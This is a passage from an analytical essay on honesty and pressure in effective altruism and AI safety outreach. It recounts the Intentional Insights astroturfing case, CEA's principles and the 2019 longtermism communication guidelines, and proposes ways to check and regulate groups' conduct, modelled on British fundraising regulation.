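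The contractors may well have been sincere, but readers still needed to know about the money, because they took the comments for the opinions of unconnected admirers. Kaufman and colleagues point out that this is misleading whether or not the contractors were paid for the time they spent commenting.

In May 2016 the director of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, told Tsipursky to stop claiming its support, but its name was still in his promotional documents in October. Contractors were still leaving compliments on his blog in late August, after Jeff Kaufman had complained publicly.

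The critics were fairly careful. They listed accusations that turned out to be wrong, including a suspicion that Tsipursky had bought likes on Facebook. The likes came from click farms, but he had paid Facebook to promote his posts, and the click farms had apparently found the posts on their own. The critics also credited him with placing articles in TIME and the Huffington Post, and disclosed their own ties to EA organizations. Intentional Insights wrote a conflict-of-interest policy after the criticism.

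In *Setting Community Norms and Values*, MacAskill (2016) said that CEA would have no association with Intentional Insights, would not give it a platform at EA conferences, and would encourage local groups not to invite its speakers. The main EA Facebook group also banned it. But MacAskill did not ban Tsipursky from the EA Forum, which CEA helped to run. He thought the conduct easily justified a three-month ban, but that neither CEA nor anyone else had the legitimacy to impose one.

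GiveWell's board had demoted one of the organization's two founders and fined each of them $5,000 for their hidden self-promotion. It could do this because they worked for GiveWell. Nobody in EA had that kind of authority over Tsipursky.

### The review panel and CEA's guiding principles

MacAskill proposed a set of principles for all of EA and a community panel to assess serious violations. The panel would first make recommendations to the offender and, if that failed, to everyone else. He disliked the existing process, in which people put up with bad conduct for months until a few volunteers spent hundreds of hours documenting it, and the accused felt ganged up on.

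A commenter who offered to argue the other side said that written rules always have loopholes, and that closing one after somebody has used it looks like persecution. The commenter also argued that most offenders are incompetent rather than malicious, and that speaking to them privately stops many of them. In the commenter's view, a public verdict would drive these people and their friends out, and EA might lose its whole community in a city. The commenter added that feminism and environmentalism have no panel whose authority everyone accepts.

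Another commenter replied that bad actors also exploit informal processes, by manipulating public opinion. Professional associations often discipline their members, and a panel with limited powers could earn authority over time. The commenter also thought a panel needn't replace private warnings, only deal with people who ignore them. That seems right, and Tsipursky had ignored several such warnings.

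CEA dropped the community panel anyway. In *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* (2017), MacAskill said he had been persuaded by worries that one organization or panel would gain too much influence, that people would squabble over the principles, and that EA would lose flexibility if somebody enforced an official view. CEA instead set up a small panel to advise only on its own decisions. Wise, one of the panel's four members, explained in *Advisory panel at CEA* (2017) that the members would not vote. Readers complained that the members were too close to CEA to provide an outside view, and Wise agreed that CEA could have gone further.

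Another member, Claire Zabel, did object to encouraging students to take Giving What We Can's pledge. She thought it was wrong in the same way as urging young people to marry before they know much about themselves. MacAskill's original panel might have considered this complaint about pressure in outreach, but the panel she actually sat on could only advise CEA.

CEA kept the principles as a statement of its own understanding of EA, which other organizations could endorse. The five principles were commitment to others, a scientific mindset, openness, integrity and a collaborative spirit. "Openness" meant being willing to consider any cause, rather than disclosing information. Honest outreach came under integrity, where CEA says "we strive to be honest and trustworthy". Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, the GiveWell founders whom the board had fined, were among the endorsers.

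MacAskill said that only community norms would enforce the rules. A commenter on the announcement thought this left EA where it had been before the dispute, relying on individuals to call out bad behavior.

The wording was also too general to have made much difference. Tsipursky had expressly denied astroturfing, so he could probably have endorsed a promise to strive for honesty without changing anything he did. A rule requiring people to tell readers when they pay someone who praises them would have been harder to sign.

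According to *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, CEA later based conference admissions partly on how well applicants understood and applied EA principles. This gives the principles some force, but an admissions team can more easily assess an applicant's understanding from a form than find out whether the applicant was honest with first-year students.

### The 2019 communication guidelines

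Two sets of guidelines from 2019 dealt with a disagreement in EA about the long-term future. Each gave one side advice on writing with the other in mind. Some people in EA hold suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to preventing suffering. Some of them expect the future to contain more bad than good, and work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Others think humanity's survival could lead to an enormously good future, which is one reason they worry so much about extinction.

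Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) for writers on the more optimistic side. He asked them to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survives, for example through some failures to align AI with human values. He also asked them to state any assumptions that the other side might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, and to avoid suggesting that concern for the long-term future is only about extinction.

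80,000 Hours, CEA, CFAR, MIRI and Open Philanthropy endorsed these guidelines, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman. The list is less broad than it looks, since Beckstead, MacAskill and Ord were all trustees of CEA.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which worked on s-risks, wrote the other set. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, feared that someone who expected a terrible future, and was willing to act on it whatever anyone else thought, might turn to violence. They made four requests of writers:

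- Minimize the risk that readers will contemplate causing human extinction.
- Present pessimistic views in a balanced way, with some of the best arguments against them.
- Promote cooperation and compromise.
- Give context for vivid descriptions of suffering.

The requests covered personal blogs, social media and scholarly publications as well as official writing. A checklist told authors to imagine their "least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that person might conclude that extinction would be a good idea.

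Both documents told writers to put truth or honesty first if it conflicted with cooperation. Beckstead added that writers shouldn't treat ideas as more plausible than they believe them to be, or cite work that doesn't deserve it.

But the firmest rule in both concerned violence. Under it, people who commit or advocate serious violence for the cause are not welcome in EA, and readers should report them. The rule covers robbing a bank for charity, but Beckstead explained that it doesn't cover a charity director who lies to donors to help the organization, because that isn't violent. He said that many of the acts the rule left out were wrong and that EA should heavily discourage them.

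Neither document was public at first. Beckstead hadn't intended to publish his, and readers had to email a colleague at Open Philanthropy for permission to share it. EAF asked readers to check with Stefan Torges, one of its directors, before sharing its guidelines.

### Knutsson's criticism

In July 2019, Torges sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a philosopher in Stockholm who had worked for EAF's research institute. That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two people who had investigated the grant.

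Knutsson (2019) accused those involved of using money and connections behind the scenes to suppress pessimistic views. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. He also understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded, and he was told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges did not press him.

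Knutsson asked both organizations about the grant, including whether Open Philanthropy had made it conditional on EAF not endorsing pessimism in public. According to his account of the correspondence, Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its page about the grant, and Torges said first that he couldn't share more information and then that EAF wasn't interested in discussing the matter.

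EAF's account of the guidelines is in *Our plans for 2020*, published under the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which EAF's s-risk work later took. The center said the guidelines would make discussion more balanced and reduce the risk of violence. It also expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in that context. It admitted it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

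So Knutsson was right that EAF, at least, saw the guidelines and the funding as connected. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for silence. EAF had its own reasons to distance itself from violence, and a funder could reasonably prefer a grantee that did so. Knutsson's suggestion that Beckstead wanted to spread his own ethical views is a guess about motives, and Knutsson admits he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his claims. A plain answer to the question about conditions might have settled much of this.

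Both documents are now public. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to review the guidelines' effects at the end of 2020 but postponed the review by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

### Can a considerate code make people less candid?

A code for considerate messaging can make writers more candid if it asks them to add information. Beckstead's guidelines mostly do this. Someone who writes that survival would be wonderful tells readers more by also admitting the assumption that future lives will be good on average. EAF asks writers to include good arguments against their own position, which has the same effect.

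EAF also recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". A reader might finish an article on preventing conflict between AI systems without learning that the author expects the future to be terrible. The clause about honesty doesn't help much here, because an author who follows the advice says nothing false and may not notice that it conflicts with the clause.

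This is close to what Breakey calls rational manipulation. EAF's fear was serious, since a reader might conclude that somebody ought to kill everyone. That is a good reason not to discuss methods or praise people who would use them, but a weaker reason for a philosopher to avoid saying that the future looks bad. Very few readers of such a paper are likely to become violent, and the rest would miss an argument they might have wanted to assess.

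AI safety groups could face the same choice. A code might tell organizers not to mention high estimates of extinction risk to first-year students, because some would panic. It would be kinder and more honest to have organizers give the estimates, explain why other experts reject them, and leave time to talk afterwards.

Secrecy makes any loss of candor worse. Readers who know that a group discourages its writers from discussing a subject can allow for the silence, but readers in the summer of 2019 didn't know that the guidelines existed. If a code influences who gets money, writers may also follow its requests more strictly than intended, because a grantee may well read "we encourage you" in a funder's document as an order.

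### Current rules on the EA Forum

The EA Forum now has something close to an enforced code for honest outreach, but it covers only what people post there. The *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which lists the moderators as of August 2025, includes the rule "Don't mislead or manipulate" and encourages users to inform rather than persuade. Moderators can delete posts, suspend accounts and ban people, and users can appeal.

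Some of the rules would have applied to Intentional Insights. Users may not use several accounts to express the same opinion, and the guide asks them not to get friends or coworkers to vote for a post. Others deal with recruitment. People who advertise a job or program should avoid trying to sell it, and the guide suggests mentioning its weaknesses. Anyone who wants to message more than ten strangers about the same thing should write a public post instead. Moderators may also ask authors to change a misleading title, and they might have objected to Drew Spartz's use of "murder".

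In 2016, MacAskill thought nobody had the legitimacy to ban Tsipursky for three months. The situation has since changed, but the moderators say they try to intervene lightly, and they can't do much about an organizer who misleads a student at a club fair.

### Who funds and advises student groups now

In January 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) said its Groups Team was not providing group support funding to AI safety groups. The team had already helped create a separate organization for such groups, according to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024).

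Kairos now does most of this work through its Pathfinder program. Covarrubias and Topaz said that each group would get $500 initially, then longer-term funding based on a budget organizers draw up with their mentors. They expected the selection bar to stay much the same as under Open Philanthropy. The program was still recruiting mentors for fall 2026 through Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!*. Mentors are well placed to pass on norms because they talk regularly with organizers and help them plan their spending.

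Open Philanthropy barred the student groups it funded from political activity and lobbying. The ban probably had more to do with the law on charitable money than with protecting students, but it shows that a funder can regulate a group's conduct as well as its spending.

Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *Group Support Grants*, a group must pass a due diligence check and sign an agreement before it gets any money, then report halfway through the grant and at the end. CEA also vets individuals through its *Funding Approved Organizer* application, which takes about an hour and may lead to a call. According to *Apply now*, CEA has closed a faster scheme that let groups skip the initial agreement. CEA could therefore reach most of the EA groups it funds by adding a rule to its standard agreement, for example one about repeated messages.

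In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, Naomi N (2026) announced that EA Funds would replace CEA's Groups team in evaluating grants to professional city and national groups. Organizers may find it easier to admit that a retreat went badly if the people who advise them no longer decide on their funding.

The Centre for Effective Altruism still offers guidance on conduct. Its *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025* has sections on outreach and members' wellbeing, and the contents list in *Start an EA local group* includes "Codes of conduct" and "Activities to be cautious about". These are resources for organizers to consult, alongside help with booking rooms and running socials.

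### Where the main rules stand

| Rule or document | Who and when | Key wording or content | Degree of adoption | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red face test | Messinger, 2022 | Could you say what you are doing without embarrassment? | Proposed | Organizers can use it if they like |
| Community review panel | MacAskill, October 2016 | Would assess "egregious violations" | Proposed | CEA dropped it by March 2017 |
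| Promise to students | CFAR, December 2016 | Use no method that would work less well if people understood it | Issued as a promise | CFAR returned to full workshops in 2025 |
| Guiding principles | Centre for Effective Altruism, March 2017 | "strive to be honest and trustworthy" | Endorsed | CEA's conferences weigh commitment to EA principles |
| Guidelines on astronomical stakes | Vollmer and colleagues, March 2019, revised September | "side with honesty" | Advice to outsiders; binding on EAF's staff and grantees, according to Knutsson | Public; review postponed to 2021 |
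| Guidelines on longtermism | Beckstead, July 2019 | "side with promoting the truth" | Endorsed, at first privately | Public |
| Advice to new organizers | CEA, 2022 | Not "to evangelize or persuade" | Advice | CEA still advises organizers on outreach |
| Outreach guide | CEA, undated | "as an invitation, not as persuasion" | Advice | CEA still advises organizers on outreach |
| Limits on funded student groups | Open Philanthropy | No political activity or lobbying | Grant condition | Kairos took over funding AI safety groups in 2025 |
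| Forum norms | EA Forum | "Don't mislead or manipulate" | Enforced | In force, with moderators listed as of August 2025 |
| Standards for AI advocacy | OpenAI, June 2026 | "be honest about whom they represent" | Issued for others to follow | Other groups can ignore them |
| Creator residency's conduct policy | Ronny Fernandez, 2026 | Unpublished | Issued to fellows | Fernandez didn't name the person who enforces it |

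None of these rules requires a group to name its donors, stop messaging someone who has said no, or keep recruitment out of an introductory course. These are the most specific demands from critics and former members, and violations of them are the easiest to spot. Organizations have been more willing to adopt general rules about honesty, which are harder to object to and whose violations are less obvious.

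### Why adoption is uneven

Many of the student organizers who heard CEA's advice in the fall of 2022 have since graduated, and their successors may never have seen it. Someone has to teach the rules again every year, but the CEA Groups Team has had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff for university groups. It decided to pause its winter retreat for organizers and its summer internship, partly to concentrate on a mentorship program that lasts between three weeks and a semester. A written rule in a group's constitution would last longer than a talk at the start of term, but new organizers would still have to read it.

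Dependence on a few funders could help a rule spread. Kairos could reach every organizer it supports by changing one document. But the same dependence makes people reluctant to complain. Knutsson thought that few people in EA would speak publicly about problems because they could lose jobs or funding. An organizer who sees another group hiding its aims may keep quiet if both rely on the same funder, and has little reason to accuse the funder itself.

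It also means that a problem at one office can affect everyone. As CEA had warned in *Important announcement for groups*, it paid out no group funding in June and July 2025, which was awkward for universities whose semesters began around then. If a funder punished an organizer's misconduct by withholding money, the students the organizer had misled would also lose their course readings and pizza.

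The third reason is that nobody can expel an AI safety group from the field. In the debate over MacAskill's panel, one commenter mentioned the CFA Institute, which certifies financial analysts and can revoke a credential that employers value over ethics violations. A student needs no credential to start a reading group, and nobody owns the words "AI safety". If Kairos withdrew its support, the group could find another donor or carry on without one.

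Universities have more control over student groups, since they can usually withdraw recognition or the use of rooms. But they are unlikely to notice a misleading course description unless a student complains, and a retreat in another state is even harder to supervise.

Codes are harder to enforce on campaign groups. PauseAI and ControlAI seek support from the public and politicians, so a ban from the EA Forum wouldn't stop them campaigning. OpenAI wrote its standards with AI campaign groups in mind, but a group that wants to halt OpenAI's most advanced work is very unlikely to let OpenAI judge its conduct. Such groups would probably take a code more seriously if they had drafted it themselves, or if their own donors asked for one.

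## How compliance could be judged

Enforcing a rule requires some way of telling when people have broken it. British charities had this problem with street fundraising, because people disagree about what counts as undue pressure. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which covers charitable fundraising in the UK, partly addresses it by limiting how far fundraisers can follow people. A fundraiser who approaches a passer-by may walk alongside them for no more than three steps, and must give up if they haven't stopped by then.

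An AI safety group can always claim that it doesn't pressure students. If it promises to send no more than two messages to a student who doesn't reply, the student can count them. AI safety groups have few rules this easy to check.

### Observable tests for the five norms

| Norm | What an outsider could check | Who holds the evidence | How a group could pass and still break the spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
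| Say who pays | Every paid video or ad names the sponsor, its main donors and whoever approved the script | Creators, agencies and sponsors hold the contracts; sponsors know their donors | Pay a creator for "general support", so that no single video counts as sponsored |
| Be open about aims, beliefs and methods | The sign-up page gives the same aims as the grant application, and says what notes organizers keep | The group and its funder | Put the aims on a policy page that nobody reads |
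| Don't pressure people, and let them leave | Recruiting messages stop after a refusal, and promised support continues | The group and the person who refused | Have a friend send the next message, or quietly stop inviting the person to socials |
| Help people reach their own view | The readings include work by real critics, and students can explain the best objection | The group has the syllabus; only students can show what they understood | Assign a weak critic, or leave five minutes for a strong one |
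| Don't present recruitment as education | The advertisement mentions recruitment, and facilitators don't pass on what students say in discussions | Advertisements are public; the group holds its selection records | Recommend students to employers over lunch, with nothing in writing |

Comparing the sign-up page with the grant application is probably the most useful of these checks. An organizer has reason to play down recruitment to first-year students and emphasize it to a funder, so a large difference suggests that either the students or the funder have been misled. BlueDot Impact would do fairly well, since it tells applicants and funders much the same thing. But student groups' grant applications are usually private, so the funder would have to publish them or let someone else read them.

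People can get around any rule that relies on counting. A limit on the number of steps, for example, wouldn't stop a fundraiser who can make someone feel guilty in two. The British code therefore includes general rules to cover tricks that nobody thought to list, such as the rule that fundraisers must not be "dishonest or manipulative" or try to make people feel guilty. It also has specific rules to settle cases that would otherwise be matters of opinion, such as the rule that fundraisers must not say a conversation is "not about fundraising" when it is. An AI safety code could similarly bar organizers from inviting a student to a dinner described as purely social and then bringing up summer fellowships.

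### Reading what groups publish

Checking public pages is the method that takes the least work. One person with a list of questions could probably review a student group's website, sign-up form and recent posts in an afternoon.

The Fundraising Regulator similarly checks charities' annual reports. Charities with incomes above £1 million must by law describe their fundraising in these reports, including how many complaints they receive. Civil Society's *Most charities now fully comply with rules on fundraising reporting, regulator finds* (2026) reports that 56% complied fully in the latest check, up from 33% in 2022. The checks may have helped, but a charity can comply fully with the reporting rules and still fundraise badly.

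An audit's main bias is that it finds only what people publish or leave traces of. Model Republic could investigate Urban Legend's influencers because they used tracking links. One website ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and the first tracking link to it appeared within two and a half hours. A sponsor who pays a flat fee doesn't need tracking links, so this kind of audit would miss that sponsor. An auditor would have to see the contracts and invoices, in confidence if necessary.

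Publishing scripts and syllabuses takes little work, because the group has already written them, and it lets outsiders notice what is missing. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* had looked through an EA group's AI safety reading list and found no substantive criticism in it. The same commenter said that when criticism of longtermism did appear, it was usually written by someone who agreed with longtermism and was setting out the counterarguments for the sake of rigor. An auditor counting critical readings should therefore include only those whose authors hold the critical view.

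But a syllabus can't show how facilitators run the sessions. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the written advice for facilitators already tells them to guide the discussion rather than win people over. The lecturing facilitators Dave described may have ignored it. Recording the sessions would show whether facilitators follow the advice, but students would then be more careful about what they said. It would be better to ask a few students afterwards which readings the group discussed and for how long.

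### Sending someone to watch

The Chartered Institute of Fundraising, the professional body for British fundraisers, also uses mystery shoppers to check on street fundraisers. A shopper has up to an hour to find the fundraisers, watch them and sign up for a regular donation, which the shopper's office then arranges to cancel. The shopper records what happened on a questionnaire, and the institute's staff decide on the balance of probabilities whether anyone broke a rule. The fundraisers' employer can appeal.

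A 2026 consultation draft of the Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *IoF Compliance Rule Book (Street)* gives an employer 100 penalty points for manipulation or undue pressure and 200 for failing to make a proper statement about who is being paid. Each point is worth £1, and the institute sends a bill once the year's total reaches 1,000. An employer with no other points could therefore commit nine acts of manipulation in a year without paying anything.

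The institute was carrying out more than 900 of these checks a year by 2016/17. Civil Society reported that the share leading to any penalty fell from nearly 60% in 2013/14 to 35% in 2016/17. Fundraisers may have started behaving better or learned to spot the shoppers.

For AI safety groups, undercover observers would work best at club fairs, information sessions and first calls, where organizers expect to meet strangers. An observer could sign up at a fair, decline the first invitation, and count the messages that followed. This would test the rule about leaving and would require only an email address and a few minutes' conversation.

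In a reading group of eight, a fake student would hear the others talk about their doubts and career plans, and deceiving them to enforce honesty would be inconsistent. The organizers could instead tell everyone at the start of term that an outsider will attend one session. People behave better when someone is watching, and a single visit will miss pressure that builds up over weeks. Still, a known outsider can see things that the organizers can't report. The fellows at the creator residency knew a reporter was there, but Transformer still described volunteers lining up for waterboarding at a party, which Fernandez said the organizers found out about only afterwards.

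### Surveying the people who left

An anonymous survey is the most direct way to find out whether people felt pressured. It takes a few hours a term, and most of that time should go to reaching people who left, because surveying only those who finished would give overly favorable results.

Suppose 60 people start a course and 40 finish it. All 40 answer the survey, and 36 say they felt free to disagree. Only five of the 20 who left reply, and two of them say they felt free to disagree. The other 15 are unknown, so if the answers are accurate, between 38 and 53 of the original 60 felt free to disagree, or 63% to 88%.

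The group knows of 38 people who said yes and seven who said no. It knows nothing about the other 15, so the answer depends on what it assumes about them.

| Assumption about the 15 who didn't reply | Calculation | Share who felt free to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None of them felt free | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| They were like the five leavers who replied | 44 of 60 | 73% |
| They were like everyone who replied | 38 of 45 | 84% |
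| All of them felt free | 53 of 60 | 88% |

If everyone who replied told the truth, the survey shows only that the true share is between 63% and 88%. The 73% figure is a reasonable guess, but it is based on five people.

A group that surveyed only its finishers would report that 36 out of 40 (90%) felt free to disagree. Three of the 20 leavers have already said they did not, so even if the other 17 (85%) did, including the leavers would bring the overall rate below 90%.

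The range is 25 percentage points wide because a quarter of the participants are missing from the data. Each extra reply narrows it by about 1.7 points, so ten more would narrow it to about 8. An organizer should therefore use a spare hour to reach people who left rather than to add questions for those who finished.

Contacting people who have left could easily break the rule about leaving them alone, so the group could ask everyone at sign-up whether they would accept one short survey if they stopped coming. Someone outside the group should send the survey and keep the answers, because an organizer who gets five replies from people who left can probably guess who wrote each one. People who finish also need this protection, since anyone hoping for a reference has a reason to say everything was fine. The outsider could publish combined results for several groups.

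Questions about whether people felt pressured or free to disagree need careful wording. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising warns that one person may feel unduly pressured by an approach that another is comfortable with. Someone who agreed with the organizers all along may say they felt free to disagree, even though they never tried to. It would help to ask people whether they disagreed about anything important, whether they said so, and what happened next.

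Even a perfect survey of all 60 would leave out people put off before the course began, such as Hawking's friend, who decided after an introductory talk that she couldn't half-join. The Fundraising Regulator surveys the public rather than just donors. Of those who had experienced door-to-door fundraising in the previous year, 51% reported a bad experience, according to Civil Society's *Most people remain uncomfortable with door-to-door fundraising, survey finds* (2026). A survey of donors alone would probably have produced a much lower figure. A student group could survey people who walk past its stall, though few are likely to stop and answer.

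### What opinions after a course can show

Participants' opinions at the end of a course don't show whether the organizers manipulated them. If 80% of those who finish think AI could cause human extinction, they may have thought so before they applied, the doubters may have dropped out, the arguments may have been good, or the organizers may have worn people down. The cause could also be a mixture of these. A wide spread of opinion wouldn't clear the organizers either, because heavy-handed pressure can persuade some participants and annoy others.

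Asking the same people the same question before and after the course would show who changed their mind and who arrived convinced. If each person uses a private code, a researcher can match the two answers without knowing names. People who drop out should answer the second survey too, or their views will again be missing from the results.

A before-and-after measure can mislead because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the course. For example, an AI company might have a serious accident in week five. The group therefore needs to compare participants with similar people who didn't take the course. If 80 people apply for 40 places, it can draw lots and ask the other 40 to wait until next term. If agreement then rises from 50% to 75% among those on the course and from 50% to 60% among those waiting, the best estimate is that the course added 15 points and the news added 10.

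With 40 people in each half, a 15-point gap is six people, which could easily be chance. A single student group will rarely have enough people to tell a real difference from chance. Kairos could combine results from many campuses, provided they all asked the same questions.

This would show that the course changed minds, but not that it manipulated anyone, since a good lecture changes minds too. To test for manipulation, researchers would have to vary the feature they suspect. Half the students could go to a five-day retreat while the other half heard the same talks over several evenings at home. If the retreat produced far more agreement but no better understanding of the arguments, the extra agreement probably came from the setting. Researchers could also tell the students months later about a real flaw in one of the studies from the course. Someone like Maya should then become less confident,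 while someone like Ruth probably wouldn't.

Judging compliance this way is expensive, and organizers have little reason to pay for it when funders mostly ask how many people started careers in AI safety. It would make more sense as an occasional research project than as a routine check.

### How Britain regulates fundraising

Fundraisers' own organisations, the Chartered Institute of Fundraising and a trade association, used to develop and control the fundraising code. In 2015, a review chaired by Sir Stuart Etherington recommended handing it to a new, independent body, and the Fundraising Regulator took it over in July 2016.

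The code isn't legally binding, but it applies to charitable fundraising whether or not the organization has registered with the regulator. Fundraisers must not be unreasonably persistent or put "undue pressure" on anyone to donate, and they must end the conversation when asked. They need evidence for their claims and must not mislead people by leaving things out. A British AI safety charity already has to follow these rules when it asks the public for donations, but the code doesn't apply when it asks students to pursue careers in AI safety.

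The Fundraising Regulator said it received 387 complaints within its remit in the year to August 2025. Of these, 56 were about repeated contact, up from 24 the year before, and another 56 were about misleading information. Complaints about pressure to donate fell by 12.1%.

Complaint figures like these are hard to interpret. According to the law firm Withers, one person who objected to collection bags from several charities accounted for 29 cases. If the regulator counted all 29 as repeated contact, everyone else made 27 such complaints, which is hardly an increase.

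Most people who are unhappy with a charity's fundraising never complain to the regulator. In 2022–23, a sample of 57 large charities received 4,056 complaints about door-to-door fundraising, Civil Society reported. The regulator received 60, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulator data shows ‘marked increase’ in complaints about door-to-door fundraising*. The gap is partly deliberate, because people have to complain to the charity first, but it means an independent body might hear about only one or two problems in a hundred, and not necessarily the worst ones. If an AI safety ombudsman received no complaints in its first year, that would be little evidence of how groups were behaving.

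Formal investigations are rarer still. The Fundraising Regulator's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) records three new ones in the year to August 2025. The regulator closed eight, including some opened in earlier years, and found 45 breaches of the code. It settles most other problems by giving advice or working with the charity to fix them.

If an organization ignores the Fundraising Regulator's recommendations, the regulator can publicize the failure, mark or remove the organization's entry in a public directory, or withdraw the badge that registered charities display. It can also refer the case to a body with legal powers, such as the Charity Commission, but its sanctions don't include fines. Since March 2019 the regulator has also named every organization it investigates. Catherine Orr, its head of casework, said this change would help the public make informed decisions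 about giving.

The Fundraising Regulator first removed a charity from its directory in March 2025, nearly nine years after the regulator opened. The charity was Leukaemia and Myeloma Research UK. Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator removes health charity from directory after code breach* (2025) reported that an agency working for the charity had repeatedly left collection bags with someone who didn't want them. In AI safety outreach, sending a student a fourth invitation after she has said no would be much the same offense.

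These sanctions work only on organizations that care about their reputation. In 2024 the Fundraising Regulator received four complaints about street fundraising near Farringdon station in London, two of which described physical and verbal altercations. It wrote several times to the two companies apparently responsible and got no answer. Its *Atoma Union CIC and Youth Works Union CIC* (2026) found that their fundraisers had in some cases put undue pressure on people, but both companies had dissolved by the time the regulator reached its decision. Student groups can disappear just as easily, and often do when their founders graduate.

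### What would carry over

The regulator spent £3.6 million in the year to August 2025 and ended the year with 37 staff. AI safety outreach is far too small to need a regulator of that size, but some of the same methods would work on a smaller scale.

One is its Fundraising Preference Service, which lets people tell charities to stop contacting them without approaching each one. About 2,700 people used it that year. AI safety groups could share a form that removes a student from the recruiting lists of every participating group, course provider and funder. It would be cheap and would deal with the problem of organizers passing names to one another.

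The practice of publishing names would need to change for student groups. It is reasonable to name a charity that has a board and a press office, but a student group may consist mainly of one 19-year-old. The body that replaces the regulator should name the group and its funder, but not individual students unless the misconduct is serious.

The complaints process would also have to move much faster than Britain's. The Fundraising Regulator's *How we deal with issues and complaints raised* asks people to give the charity at least four weeks to respond. The regulator then aims to finish informal cases within six months and formal investigations within a year, by which time an eight-week course would be long over. For a complaint about unwanted messages, a week for the group to reply and another for a decision should be enough. As in Britain, the group should see a draft decision and be able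 to correct the facts, and either side should be able to ask an outsider to review the result.

The regulator's funding would be the hardest part to copy. About 83% of its income comes from a voluntary levy on charities that spend at least £100,000 a year on fundraising. One weakness is that charities can refuse to pay. By late March 2026, 63 hadn't paid, and the regulator had marked them in red in its directory, according to Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator reports charities to commission over levy non-payment* (2026). But the most that any charity owed in the year to August 2025 was £18,750, about 0.6% of what the levy raised, so no charity could threaten the regulator by withdrawing its money. An equivalent body for AI safety would probably get most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and might have to investigate a complaint about Coefficient Giving or its grantees.

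### Who could play the regulator's part

Funders have the most power. Kairos could require every group it supports to publish its syllabus, take part in the leavers' survey and use the shared opt-out form. It could also hold back part of the money until a group complied, as CEA did with stipends. But a funder makes a poor judge because it has a stake in the result. Kairos has to persuade Coefficient Giving that its program works, and each complaint it upholds makes its record look worse. Funders would do better to set the conditions and leave someone else to decide whether a group has broken them.

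CEA's community health team is the obvious candidate within EA to judge compliance, because it already takes confidential reports about people's conduct and has experience handling them carefully. But it has a conflict of interest, because CEA also runs events and advises organizers, and a complaint like Dave's about a retreat could require the team to judge its own colleagues. Coefficient Giving has also been a major funder of CEA. Many AI safety groups no longer have much to do with EA, so they might reasonably ask why CEA should judge them. The team could still help by training whoever takes on the job, and by passing on complaints about outreach if the person who made them agrees.

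Universities have no stake in whether students worry about AI. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* explained that UK student unions already oversee clubs and approve their budgets. A union could easily deal with a misleading poster or an organizer who won't stop sending messages, but it would struggle to decide whether a syllabus treats skeptics fairly.

That leaves a small new body, perhaps one or two people and a part-time board. Most of the board should come from outside AI safety, and at least one member should think that the danger is exaggerated. The Fundraising Regulator's conflict-of-interest rules, which require board members to declare their interests before they join and leave the room when a case involves them, would suit it well. One percent of Kairos's current funding from Coefficient Giving would provide $250,000 a year. Funders could pay several years in advance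 so that an unwelcome decision didn't immediately threaten anyone's salary.

Such a body could cover courses, retreats and student groups. It would have less influence over political campaigns and sponsored videos, because the groups behind them don't depend on Kairos and often have lawyers. Journalists would remain the main check on those, though some outlets have ties to one side. The body couldn't fine a campaign group that refused to take part, but it could list the refusal in red, as the British directory does.
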